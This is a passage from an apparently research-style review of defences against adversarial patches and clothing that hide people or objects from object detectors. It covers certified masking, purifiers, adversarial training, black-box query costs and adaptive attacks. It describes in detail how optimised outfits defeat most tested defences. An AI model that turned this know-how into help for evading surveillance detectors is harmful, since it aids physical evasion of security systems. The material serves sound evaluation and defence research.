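| SAC | repeats the attack from the original paper | easily bypassed |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | adds the locator's output to the attack's loss | vulnerable |
| LGS | makes the patch smoother | easily bypassed |
| NutNet | repeats the attack from the original paper | more vulnerable than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | repeats the attack from the original paper | fairly robust |
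| Zmask, Jedi | suppresses strong activations or high entropy | fairly robust |
| PAD | makes the patch match its surroundings | largely unaffected |

Zmask and Jedi withstand the adaptive attack because a patch with the low entropy or weak activations needed to evade them also has less effect on the detector. However, both had low scores before the adaptive attack, so their robustness means only that they lose little more. SAC was robust to an adaptive attack in its original paper, unlike here, but that test used the kind of noise patch it was trained on.

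PAD and DIFFender are robust partly because gradient-based attacks on them are difficult. Segment Anything blocks the gradient in PAD, and random sampling makes DIFFender's gradient unreliable. This protection is weaker than it appears, since Chiang and colleagues broke Hayes's blind defence by approximating a masking step that also blocked the gradient. Zheng and colleagues did not use such an approximation on PAD, so its score measures only its robustness to one indirect attack.

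A certified defence avoids this uncertainty within the limits of its proof. Zheng and colleagues tested two such defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, against T-SEA patches on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. With one patch, AP50 on YOLOv3 was 32.20% with no defence, 68.50% with DetectorGuard, 69.16% with ObjectSeeker, 86.57% with PAD and 87.42% with NutNet. The order was similar on Faster R-CNN, where ObjectSeeker scored 71.45% and NutNet 86.12%.

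These are AP50 scores under one attack, and they do not measure how many objects the proof covers. On YOLOv3, a defender gives up about 18 points in return for a guarantee that none of the purifiers can offer. A second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's score by only 0.25 points, but the number of masks it has to try grows exponentially with the number of patches, and the study has no results for either certified defence against three patches.

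## Queries and model runs: what the defence spends and what it makes an attacker spend

The defender runs models on every image the camera delivers, and a black-box attacker also needs model runs to search for a pattern that works. A defence that needs many runs per image does not necessarily lengthen the attacker's search.

### Runs per image

Adversarial training adds extra passes only during training, so the trained detector still runs once per image. A locator such as SAC runs its own network once, and then the detector runs on the masked image. A diffusion purifier such as DIFFender runs its network once for each denoising step, which is why it took 12 seconds per image in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

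Certified masking runs the model on dozens or hundreds of copies of the image, each with a different part covered, without trying to find the patch. If the masks together cover every possible patch position, at least one copy contains no trace of the patch. The remaining problem is to decide which copy to trust.

### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solved this problem for image classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that give an image several labels, still ranks it as the best certified defence for single-label classifiers.

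The defender first estimates the side $p$ of the largest patch to be covered and chooses the number $k$ of mask positions along each axis. For an image $n$ pixels wide, the step $s$ between masks and the mask width $m$ are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the area) and six positions per axis, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. That gives 36 masks, and any 32-pixel square lies wholly under at least one of them. The defence then works as follows:

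1. Run the classifier on the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the majority label. Take a mask that produced a different label, keep it in place, and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask.
3. If all these two-mask images get the same label as the first mask alone, return it. Otherwise discard that first mask and try the next one that disagreed with the majority.
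4. If none of them passes, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch on a picture of a dog makes the classifier output "cat" under 34 of the 36 first masks, "fox" under one and "dog" under the one that covers the patch. The defence tests "fox" by adding each of 36 second masks to the mask that gave that label. One of them covers the patch and changes the label to "dog", so the defence discards "fox". It tests "dog" in the same way. The first mask already covers the patch, so the label stays "dog" under every second mask, and the defence returns it. The total is 108 runs, 36 for the first masks and 36 for each of the two tests.

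The proof assumes only that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The defence then never returns a wrong label. A wrong label cannot be unanimous in the first round, because one mask removes the patch and gives the right label. It cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks also removes the patch. If the right label is in the minority, the first-round mask that removes the patch passes the second round, so the defence never falls back on a wrong majority.

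The guarantee covers one patch with any content in any position, provided it is no larger than the estimated size. Checking the condition requires the true label, so a defender can certify labelled test images but not a new image from the camera. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, the condition held for 62.1% of test images. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier.

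Most clean images need little more than the first 36 runs. In the worst case, all but one of the masks give a label different from the majority label, and the total is 36 × 36 = 1,296 runs. An attacker who cannot change the label could therefore still try to slow the system down with a patch whose effect varies from mask to mask. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant that compares masks with different labels in pairs and needs at most 71 runs. It certifies the same images but has slightly lower clean accuracy.

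Using fewer masks reduces the number of model runs, but each mask has to be larger. With two positions per axis there are four masks, each 128 pixels wide and covering a third of the picture, and certified accuracy falls from 62.2% to 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) instead saves computation because it can apply the masks to an intermediate feature map, so the layers before it run only once.

### ObjectSeeker: hiding half the picture

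A detector outputs a list of boxes, so there is no single label for the masked copies to agree on. ObjectSeeker, the certified detector defence by Xiang and colleagues, also avoids the need to estimate the patch's size:

1. Draw $k$ evenly spaced vertical lines and $k$ horizontal ones across the image. For each line, black out one side and run the detector, then black out the other side and run it again.
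2. Run the detector once on the unmasked image.
3. Drop each box from a masked image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image, since it is probably a duplicate.
4. Group the remaining boxes that largely overlap and merge each group into one box.
5. Return these boxes together with those from the unmasked image.

With the default $k$ of 30, this takes 4 × 30 + 1 = 121 runs. Any line that does not cross the patch gives a mask that removes the whole patch, whatever its shape. The detector then has to recognise the object from what is visible on the other side of the line.

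An attacker who knows the procedure could try to exploit step 3 by creating a false box on the unmasked image that absorbs the correct one. The certificate allows for this. Let $b$ be a box found on a copy without the patch, and $g$ the true box. The final output always contains a box of the right class that covers more than this share of the object:

$$\frac{0.6\,|b|-|b\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

Here $|b|$ is the area of $b$, and $|b\setminus g|$ is the area of the part of $b$ outside the true box. Suppose a person's true box has 9,600 pixels, and on a masked copy the detector finds a 6,000-pixel box that lies entirely inside it. A false box can absorb the detected box only by covering more than 3,600 of its pixels, so the output still covers more than 37.5% of the true box.

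To certify an object, the program looks for such a box for every position the patch could take. By default, any share above zero is enough. This therefore guarantees only that one patch cannot make the detector miss the object entirely. The box may still be inaccurate, and the detector may also report false ones.

Certified recall is the share of all objects for which the proof succeeds. These results are percentages for the detector YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the image. The detector's threshold was set to find 80% of objects on clean images (60% for COCO). KITTI is a dataset of driving scenes.

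| Dataset | Clean AP50, no defence | Clean AP50, ObjectSeeker | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch close by | Certified, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| KITTI | 93.2 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |

The defence reduces clean accuracy only slightly, but for a patch worn on the body (last column), the proof covers fewer than one object in five. This is partly because almost half the objects in COCO take up less than 1% of the image, so a patch of that size can cover them completely. A detector may still find many objects that lack a certificate, but there is no proof that it would find them under a better attack.

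### What several patches do to the count

Both methods extend to several patches by trying every pair of masks for two patches and every triple for three. The table gives the number of distinct combinations, based on 36 masks for PatchCleanser and ten lines in each direction for ObjectSeeker. The ObjectSeeker figures are upper limits, because some combinations black out the same area.

| Number of patches | PatchCleanser, first round only | ObjectSeeker |
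|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 41 |
| 2 | 666 | 821 |
| 3 | 8,436 | 11,481 |

At about 19 milliseconds per run, ObjectSeeker would need 15 seconds per image for two patches and more than three and a half minutes for three. The proof also covers fewer objects. With two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images, certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches on the object. These figures are estimates because Xiang and colleagues could check only a sample of the possible pairs of patch positions.

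### Frames per second

ObjectSeeker's published running times are for ten lines per direction, or 41 model runs per image. With images 1,280 pixels wide, one graphics card took 770.6 ms per image and eight cards took 117.4 ms. Halving the width to 640 pixels cut the eight-card time to 39.6 ms, which is fast enough for video at 25 frames per second, and hardly changed certified recall (58.8% to 58.4%). At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%. The default setting needs three times as many runs, so the same eight cards would process about eight frames per second at 640 pixels.

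Cameras in cars or on lamp posts rarely have access to eight graphics cards. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a purifier for small embedded computers. Like PAD, it computes the mutual information between neighbouring windows, here 50 pixels wide. It then uses an isolation forest to select the most anomalous 1% of windows. An isolation forest scores a data point as unusual if a few random splits separate it from the rest. PatchBlock simplifies the selected windows by dropping the weaker components of a matrix decomposition. All of this runs on the CPU, leaving the graphics chip free for the detector.

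In the paper's person-detection tests, PatchBlock took 0.782 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin, a common board for robots and vehicles, and 1.384 seconds on the smaller Orin Nano. These times do not support the paper's description of the method as suitable for real-time use. Running PatchBlock in parallel with the detector keeps the detector from adding time, but does not reduce the time PatchBlock itself takes.

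| Defence | Hardware | Time per image | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (classifier) | one graphics card | 16.7 ms | 60 |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | one graphics card | 78.8 ms | 12.7 |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | one graphics card | 672.4 ms | 1.5 |
| ObjectSeeker, 41 runs, 1,280 pixels | one graphics card | 770.6 ms | 1.3 |
| ObjectSeeker, 41 runs, 640 pixels | eight graphics cards | 39.6 ms | 25 |
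| PatchBlock, without the detector | laptop | 326 ms | 3.1 |
| PatchBlock, without the detector | Jetson Orin | 782 ms | 1.3 |
| PatchBlock, without the detector | Jetson Orin Nano | 1,384 ms | 0.7 |

PatchBlock's accuracy is also uncertain. On the Inria photographs, it raised the score for detecting people from 14.28% to 92.86%, but those values equal 2/14 and 13/14, which would fit a test with very few people in it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give no score for clean images with the defence switched on.

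A slow defence can still be useful if it runs on only some of the frames. A person who walks past a camera for ten seconds appears in 250 frames at 25 frames per second, and a defence that handles one frame per second would check ten of them.

### How a black-box attacker searches

A black-box attacker cannot access the model's gradient and must estimate it from the model's outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can change the pattern slightly, check whether the score drops, and keep changing the pattern in the direction that lowers the score.

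Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, applied this to detectors. They did not search over the patch's pixels. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of 120 numbers $z$ into a natural-looking picture, and searched over those numbers. In each round, the program adds $n$ different random changes $\epsilon_i$, scaled by $\sigma$, to the current list. It generates a patch from each result, pastes it onto people in a set of photographs, and records the loss $L_i$, which is based on the detector's confidence that it sees a person. The estimated gradient is

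$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\,\epsilon_i$$

For a single number with $\sigma=0.1$, suppose a change of $+1$ gives a loss of 0.6 and a change of $-1$ gives 0.8. The estimate is (0.6 − 0.8) / (2 × 0.1) = −1, so raising the number should lower the loss, and the program raises it.

The largest searches used 110 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds, which Lapid and colleagues count as 110,000 queries. But each candidate's loss is averaged over photographs, so the detector runs more times than that. With 100 photographs per average, it would run 11 million times. In digital tests on undefended detectors, the best patches lowered average precision from 94.0% to 28.6% on YOLOv5s and from 95.4% to 57.3% on a transformer-based detector.

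The number of queries depends heavily on what the attacker varies. The shadow attack by Zhong and colleagues needs only about 100 because it has just six numbers to find, the coordinates of its triangle's corners. It moves a group of candidate triangles, drawing each towards the best position found so far. Fainter shadows need more queries. With a shadow that keeps 20% of the sign's lightness, the attack needed an average of 27 queries on one set of signs and 98 on the other, compared with 293 and 343 for a shadow that keeps 70%. To make a shadow that works in front of a real camera, the attack tests each candidate on the original image and ten randomly altered versions, so each candidate takes 11 queries.

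Hiding the confidence scores makes the attacker's search much longer. *GRAPHITE* (2020) attacks traffic sign classifiers that return only a label. It used 126,000 queries on average to design stickers that produce a chosen wrong label and keep working when the view changes. In a field test, one such design fooled the classifier in 201 of 210 photographs.

### Query counts before and after a defence

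The available comparisons come from digital attacks on classifiers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a small classifier with faint whole-image noise, and found that adversarial training increased the number of queries needed. Attacks can still be feasible despite this increase. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports an attack that cut an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 47.16% with at most 5,000 queries per image. Successful attacks took 569 queries on average, or about 11 seconds at 20 ms per run.

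The measured benefit of a defence also depends on which attack the tester chooses. *BlackboxBench* (2023) ran many black-box attacks against defended classifiers. Two attacks that see only labels often failed to fool the classifier on even one image, so a defender who tested only with them would have concluded that the model was secure. Two others, based on random search, succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence. *BlackboxBench* concludes that some defences mainly make an attack take more effort.

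Average query counts can mislead as well, because they usually include only successful attacks. Suppose five attacks take 50 queries each and five take 350, for an average of 200. A defence that doubles the first five to 100 queries each and stops the other five lowers the average to 100, even though it has made every attack harder. Papers therefore need to report the success rate and the query budget with the average.

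The evidence includes no test that runs the same physical patch search against a detector before and after adversarial training or inpainting. Lapid and colleagues list adversarial training among the countermeasures they did not investigate. The classifier results are a weak substitute because they concern noise fitted to one image, while a printed patch has to work across many scenes.

It is hard to predict how a purifier would change the number of queries an attack needs. A masking step that blocks gradients does not hinder a search that uses only the final scores. But if the purifier removes every candidate patch completely, all candidates get the same score and the attacker cannot tell which are better. A slow purifier also makes each query slower. With one photograph per candidate, 110,000 queries take 37 minutes at 20 ms each, almost a day at ObjectSeeker's 770.6 ms, and 15 days at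 DIFFender's 12 seconds. This delay matters only if the attacker cannot run several copies of the system at once.

### Why more queries need not mean more security

An attacker may not need to query the target. In the tests by Lapid and colleagues, a patch optimised on the small detector Tiny-YOLOv3 lowered YOLOv5s to 36.0%, compared with 28.6% for a patch optimised on YOLOv5s itself. The transferred patch therefore did almost nine tenths as much damage without any queries to YOLOv5s. *RobustBlack* (2024) also describes hybrid attacks that start from a substitute model and use queries only to refine the result.

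Tests of PBCAT showed that adversarial training weakens transfer attacks. But those tests used patches made on an undefended model, and an attacker who knows the training method could train a similar detector and use it to search for patches instead.

An attacker also has to search only once for a universal patch, which can then be printed any number of times, whereas digital noise fitted to one image has to be computed again for the next. If a defence raised the search from 110,000 queries to 1.1 million, an attacker who printed 1,000 shirts would average 1,100 queries per shirt.

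Query limits help most when the model is an online service that can count requests and block an account. A passer-by usually can't see a surveillance camera's output, so the camera's owner has no queries to limit. The attacker either transfers a patch made on another model or buys the same product and uses it to search for a patch in private. A useful test of a defended detector would therefore report the attack's success at several numbers of queries, starting with a transferred patch and no queries.

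## Attackers who know the defence and patterns that cover the whole object

An attacker who buys the product to search for a patch in private can also find out which defence it runs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that works. Patches made for an undefended detector are a poor test of a defence because nobody designed them to get past it.

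The purifier built by Zhang and colleagues splits an image into detail at several scales and blurs the regions where the detail is unusually strong. Under attack with no defence, an ordinary Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 36.99%. With the purifier, it scored 83.75% against patches made for the undefended detector, but only 58.78% against the strongest adaptive attack, which removed more than half of the apparent benefit.

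Zhang and colleagues tested the defence against three kinds of adaptive attack, and it scored 71.68%, 71.85% and 58.78%. If they had tried only the first two, they would have overestimated the defence by about 13 points. When they put the same purifier in front of an adversarially trained detector, the previously strongest attack became the weakest. Evaluators should therefore test each version of a defence against several adaptive attacks and report the lowest score.

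### How a defence can hide its weakness

Suppose a purifier masks any region with a patch score above 0.5, and a patch scores 0.51. A slightly weaker pattern would score 0.49 and stay in the picture. But the threshold's output is the same for all scores above 0.5, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show that a small change would help. A gradient-based attack then fails, and the defence looks robust even though a slightly different pattern would succeed.

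Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. The first is a step with no useful gradient, such as a threshold. The second is randomness. The third is a long chain of computation, as in a purifier that runs a network many times in a row, where the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large.

Randomness can hide a weakness from a test based on single runs without removing it. Suppose a change to the patch raises the attacker's score by 1 on average, but the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10. A single run then gives the correct direction of the effect only 54% of the time. The average of 400 runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 and gives the correct direction 98% of the time.

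Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks designed to get around this, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of the seven. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

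Purifiers are especially prone to this problem because most contain a threshold, a random step or a long computation. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers based on image compression, also warns that a defence is not robust just because its gradient is hard to compute. PAD and DIFFender benefited from hard-to-compute gradients in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

### What an evaluator should check and report

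Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of its gradients. They wrote the list for small changes to a whole image, but each check has an equivalent for patches:

| Check | If the attack works properly | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one attack step with many | Many steps do more damage | One step does more |
| Compare attacks with and without access to the model | Access helps | The attack without access does more damage |
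| Remove the limit on the attack | It always succeeds | Some attacks still fail |
| Try random patterns | They find nothing that the gradient-based attack missed | They succeed where it failed |
| Loosen the limit, for example with a larger patch | Success rises clearly | Success hardly changes |

Li and colleagues trained three detectors with PBCAT and tested each on patches made for all three. Each detector was most vulnerable to the patches made for it, so PBCAT passes the second check. The Faster R-CNN version, for example, scored 77.6% against the patches made for it, and 80.7% and 83.1% against those made for the other two.

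Passing all five checks is only slight evidence that the gradients are sound, though failing one is good evidence that the test was weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient proof, although it does not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

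A report on a defended detector should state:

- what the attacker knew, and whether the attack ran against the whole system, including the mask, the fill and the detector
- how the evaluator dealt with every step that blocks or randomises the gradient
- how many steps and restarts the attack used, and whether more of them lowered the score further
- the score under each adaptive attack, with the lowest as the main result
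- the scores for several patch sizes, for patches made on other models, and for a harmless pattern of the same size.

### A larger patch

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, from the same research group as AdvOD and PBCAT, begins with an experiment on patch size. The defence was FNC, which limits unusually large values inside the network and makes no assumption about patch size.

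The standard patch has sides equal to a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. The researchers enlarged it in stages to 1.5 times that width, or 2.25 times the area. For a person in a box of 60 by 160 pixels, the patch grows from about 34 to 51 pixels across, and from 12% to 27% of the box. Its resolution stayed at 300 by 300 pixels, so the attacker had no extra pixels to optimise.

At the standard patch size, Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 37.30% without a defence and at least 53.01% with FNC. Against patches made for the defended detector, FNC gave no significant benefit once they were one and a half times as wide. Against patches made for the undefended detector, AP50 with FNC stayed above 60% at every size. A tester who used only those patches would have concluded that FNC works at any patch size, although a score that hardly changes as the patch grows is one of the warning signs.

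### One outfit against nine defences

A person carrying a very large board would look odd, so the researchers put the pattern on clothing instead. Their attack, Texture3D, optimises the pattern on a shirt and trousers worn by a rendered 3D figure. It can change each point of the pattern separately, with only a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring points. The researchers used 376 background scenes to make the patterns and 130 others to test them.

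The nine defences tested were the adversarially trained AdvOD; the purifiers LGS, IDBD (called EPGF in PBCAT's results), SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard; the feature filters FNC and APE; and the trained frame UDF.

On rendered figures, clothing made for the undefended Faster R-CNN defeated seven of the nine defences, reducing AP50 to 5.32% or less. AdvOD scored 62.65% and FNC 7.59%, so the researchers made a pattern for each, which reduced AdvOD to 5.97% and FNC to 0.91%. Results were similar on a second detector, FCOS, where no defence scored above 6.74%.

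A fourth pattern targeted the undefended detector, AdvOD and FNC at once. The researchers had all four patterns printed on fabric and sewn into shirts and trousers. Two people, 178 to 188 cm tall, wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector drew no "person" box with confidence and IoU both above 0.5.

The table gives, as percentages, the attack success rates for the sewn clothes on Faster R-CNN and the AP50 for the rendered version of the three-model pattern. For the defender, lower is better in the first four columns of figures and higher is better in the last.

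| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Made for AdvOD | Made for FNC | Made for all three | Made for all three, rendered (AP50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 | 0.19 |
| AdvOD | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 | 11.08 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 | 0.76 |
| UDF | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 | 1.65 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 | 1.19 |
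| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 | 17.24 |
| APE | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 | 0.36 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 | 0.60 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 | 0.60 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 3.71 |

Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector hid the wearer from AdvOD in 5.47% of frames, while clothes designed to fool AdvOD itself hid the wearer in 76.56%. Testing with only the first set of clothes would have made it seem that adversarial training had almost solved the problem.

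The outfit made for three models succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against every defence. Seven of the nine defences were not used to make it, so an attacker who targeted one of those seven could probably succeed more often. For all four outfits, the results with SAC and NAPGuard were the same as with no defence, which suggests that these two hardly ever masked the clothes.

Jedi scored best against the rendered three-model pattern but ranked fifth against the sewn version. The researchers attribute its good digital result to unrealistic rendering. A purifier may therefore not do better on real photographs, even though a digital attacker has more freedom, because the statistics the purifier relies on also change.

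Two features of the test limit how precisely it can rank the defences. Every percentage for the sewn clothes is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each outfit was tested on 128 frames. A single frame would then change the result by about 0.8 percentage points. Frames from one video of one person also resemble each other.

The IoU threshold of 0.5 may also exaggerate how well the clothes hide someone. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on the undefended Faster R-CNN. The repeating pattern AdvTexture succeeded in 99.98% of cases at a threshold of 0.5 but only 21.73% at 0.1, because in most cases the detector had found the person but drawn an inaccurate box. The paper's own camouflage pattern, AdvCaT, stayed above 99% at both thresholds. The clothing study gives results only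 for 0.5, so an alarm that responds to any "person" box might catch people wearing the clothes more often than the table suggests.

### Whether PBCAT has faced the same attack

PBCAT scored 60.2% against AdvTexture and 56.4% against AdvCaT, both adaptive attacks. These scores do not establish that it solved the problem that defeated AdvOD, because Li and colleagues did not test it against Texture3D and the clothing study did not include it.

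Texture3D gives the attacker more freedom than AdvTexture, which has to repeat across the fabric, or AdvCaT, which has to look like camouflage in a few fixed colours. AdvOD scored 30.5% against AdvTexture and 39.6% against AdvCaT in Li and colleagues' tests, compared with 5.97% against Texture3D in the clothing study. The rendering method and backgrounds were largely the same, so the extra freedom probably explains most of the difference. If PBCAT lost the same proportion of its score, it would score 8 to 12% against Texture3D. This is only a rough guess, and PBCAT might lose less because it also trains on strong local patterns.

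The videos that Li and colleagues used as a physical check, which came from the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, also cannot show that PBCAT is better than AdvOD, or that either would withstand clothes designed to fool it. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvOD on 192 frames of each attack from the same source, and its AP50 was 99.01% and 100%, which leaves almost no room for PBCAT to do better. The clothes in those frames were designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN.

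Zhang and colleagues write that no unconstrained texture attack exists, and they too tested only AdvTexture and AdvCaT. Texture3D, which has the same first author as their paper, comes close to being unconstrained. Testing PBCAT against it would be the most informative next experiment on adversarial training for this threat.

### Why adversarial training is incomplete

Adversarial training protects only against attacks that resemble those in training, and even for those, its search for the worst case is approximate. AdvOD's results support the first claim. Its training noise changes each pixel by at most 4/255, while a printed garment can completely change the pixels on most of the body.

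The protection, however, extends somewhat beyond the attacks used in training. Although AdvOD was not trained on adversarial clothing, it detected most people who wore clothes designed to fool other models. Its training had removed the weaknesses that those patterns exploit, but an attacker who searched for the remaining weaknesses still found them.

The obvious remedy, training on adversarial clothing patterns, has two obstacles. First, very large training patches made PBCAT less robust. Second, generating the patterns would take too much computation, because the clothing study optimised each one for 100 epochs against a fixed model, and adversarial training needs new attacks throughout training. A trainer would have to use much weaker approximations, and the detector might then learn to resist only those.

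Every test also uses an approximate search for the strongest attack. The 76.56% success rate against AdvOD is the best result of one attack method, and a better method could raise it. Even a careful evaluation therefore gives only an upper estimate of a trained detector's robustness.

### Why purification is incomplete

According to one argument, purification fails on clothing because the pattern has no edge within the object where a purifier could cut it out. SAC and NAPGuard fit this explanation, since both learned to find compact patches. Hayes's scattered-pixel attack had already shown that a purifier can miss an attack that does not form a compact region.

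But some purifiers look for unusual texture, so they do not need an edge. On the videos of people in adversarial clothing, Zhang and colleagues measured these AP50 scores (in per cent) for Faster R-CNN without adversarial training. The last two columns show results for rendered clothing made against each defence.

| Defence | AdvTexture, filmed | AdvCaT, filmed | AdvTexture, adaptive | AdvCaT, adaptive |
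|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 5.94 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| LGS | 0.44 | 98.83 | 3.91 | 4.25 |
| Jedi | 80.36 | 92.85 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| Zhang and colleagues' purifier | 85.94 | 18.95 | 15.86 | 4.71 |

Purification can therefore work very well against clothing not designed to evade it, although a purifier that stops one pattern may fail on the other. All three purifiers did badly once attackers took them into account. The filmed and rendered tests also differ in other ways, but the undefended scores are close to zero in both, so a change in difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such large drops. A purifier relies on a measurable difference between the pattern and ordinary clothes, and an adaptive attacker can reduce that difference.

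Even if a purifier finds the whole pattern, filling it in removes most of the person. When the pattern covers a shirt and trousers, little more than the head, hands and shoes is left.

In the clothing study, SAC lowered the detector's AP50 from 88.52% to 48.46% when the rendered figures wore harmless random patterns, presumably because it masked the clothes. Jedi also made some of the sewn outfits better at hiding the wearer. Clothes made for FNC hid the wearer in 78.12% of frames without a defence and in 96.88% with Jedi.

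The detector can sometimes still find the person after the fill. Zhang and colleagues' purifier blurs the pattern and so keeps the body's outline, which may help explain its result of 85.94% on the filmed AdvTexture clothes. An image generator could also paint an ordinary coat over the pattern. But it would have to infer from the remaining parts that a person is there, and a generator that readily paints people could also add some who do not exist.

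### An inpainter that an attacker can influence

A learned inpainting model is a neural network, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it as well as the detector. Khachaturov and colleagues manipulated inpainting models used for image editing, with a technique they call markpainting. They wanted to help owners protect their pictures, for example by making a watermark reappear when someone tries to paint it out.

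The technique makes small changes to the pixels outside the mask so that the inpainter fills the hole with content the attacker has chosen. It works because a good inpainter fills the hole based on the whole picture. Khachaturov and colleagues tested six models on 16 photographs, with masks covering 5 to 20% of the image and plain red, green or blue as the target. They measured how far the filled area was from the target, using a score that combines pixel differences with visual similarity.

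Changes that they describe as usually invisible reduced this distance by 17% for the least affected model and by 57% for the most affected. Their summary gives reductions of 38% and 78%, but those are for a limit six times as large. The more advanced models were easier to steer.

An adaptive test of a purifier with a learned inpainter therefore has to include the inpainter, however accurate the mask is.

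The results do not show that a printed version would work. Khachaturov and colleagues could edit every pixel outside the mask, while someone wearing a patch controls only the rest of their clothes. Printing and photography also change the colours and blur fine detail. In a test on one picture, blurring, JPEG compression and changes in brightness or contrast each weakened the effect considerably. The edits usually did not transfer well to other inpainters. The experiments did not involve a detector, so they did not test whether the steered fill could hide a person or create a false one.

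The attacker might not know the mask in advance, but this is a weaker obstacle. Khachaturov and colleagues also made changes that work for many possible masks, though their success depended strongly on the model and the picture. A defender can avoid this risk by filling the mask with black, because the attacker can't influence a constant fill. The attacker could still try to influence where the mask goes.

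### Whether angle, distance and light protect the defender

Defenders often reply that real attacks are weaker than these results suggest, because a printed pattern has to keep working as the angle, distance and light change. The tests partly support this. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that printed patches became less effective as the camera moved away.

In the clothing study, most defences worked best when the wearer was side-on to the camera, because less of the pattern is visible from that angle. At four metres, the three-model outfit succeeded against every defence in more than 80% of frames taken from the front, which is the main view a camera gets of a person walking towards it.

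Averaged over all angles, the outfit became less effective with distance against every defence except AdvOD and Jedi, which did worse at longer range. AdvOD probably did worse because it is weak at detecting small objects. In the front and back views, LGS and UDF improved markedly beyond six metres, while Jedi and IDBD did better at close range. The attack's success rate stayed above 20% against every defence at every distance. Distance alone gave almost no protection, since the success rate with no defence averaged 99.22% across the distances in the front and back views.

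Attackers can also design patterns to withstand physical changes. When Hu, Chu and colleagues simulated how fabric bends and shifts while optimising their camouflage, the sewn clothes succeeded in 85.94% of cases, compared with 19.27% without the simulation. Raters gave the camouflage 4.89 out of 7 for naturalness, close to the 5.05 for ordinary camouflage, so a guard might not notice it. More recently, *AdvTiles* (2026) reported an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors for another camouflage pattern, and tested sewn clothes at various distances and angles. *VFACamou* describes printed textures that stayed effective outdoors as the wearer's pose, angle and distance changed.

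A stronger version of the reply is that a detector has many frames in which to find the same person. The three-model outfit hid its wearer from AdvOD in 64.84% of frames over a full turn, so the detector found the person in about a third of them. An alarm that needs only one detection would probably catch a wearer who turns around in front of the camera. If each frame had an 80% chance of a miss and the frames were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 11%. But consecutive frames are very similar, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely.

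*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) targets this advantage by optimising a shirt, trousers and hat together over whole walking sequences, and reports stable evasion throughout. Tests of surveillance systems should therefore count both the single frames and the complete walks past the camera in which the person goes undetected.

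## Choosing between the two defences, or combining them

Neither defence stops an attacker who has optimised a whole outfit against it. A defender therefore gets partial protection and must accept lower accuracy on ordinary images, longer running time, or both.

### How often attacks must occur for a defence to pay

Suppose a defence lowers a detector's score by $c$ points on clean images and raises it by $g$ points on attacked ones. If a share $q$ of all images contain an attack, the defence changes the average score by $qg-(1-q)c$, which is positive when

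$$q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

The table applies this to AP50 scores from Li and colleagues, who attacked each defence adaptively on the Inria photographs, and from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, in which the attacker did not know about the purifier.

| Defence | Attacker | $c$ | $g$ | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
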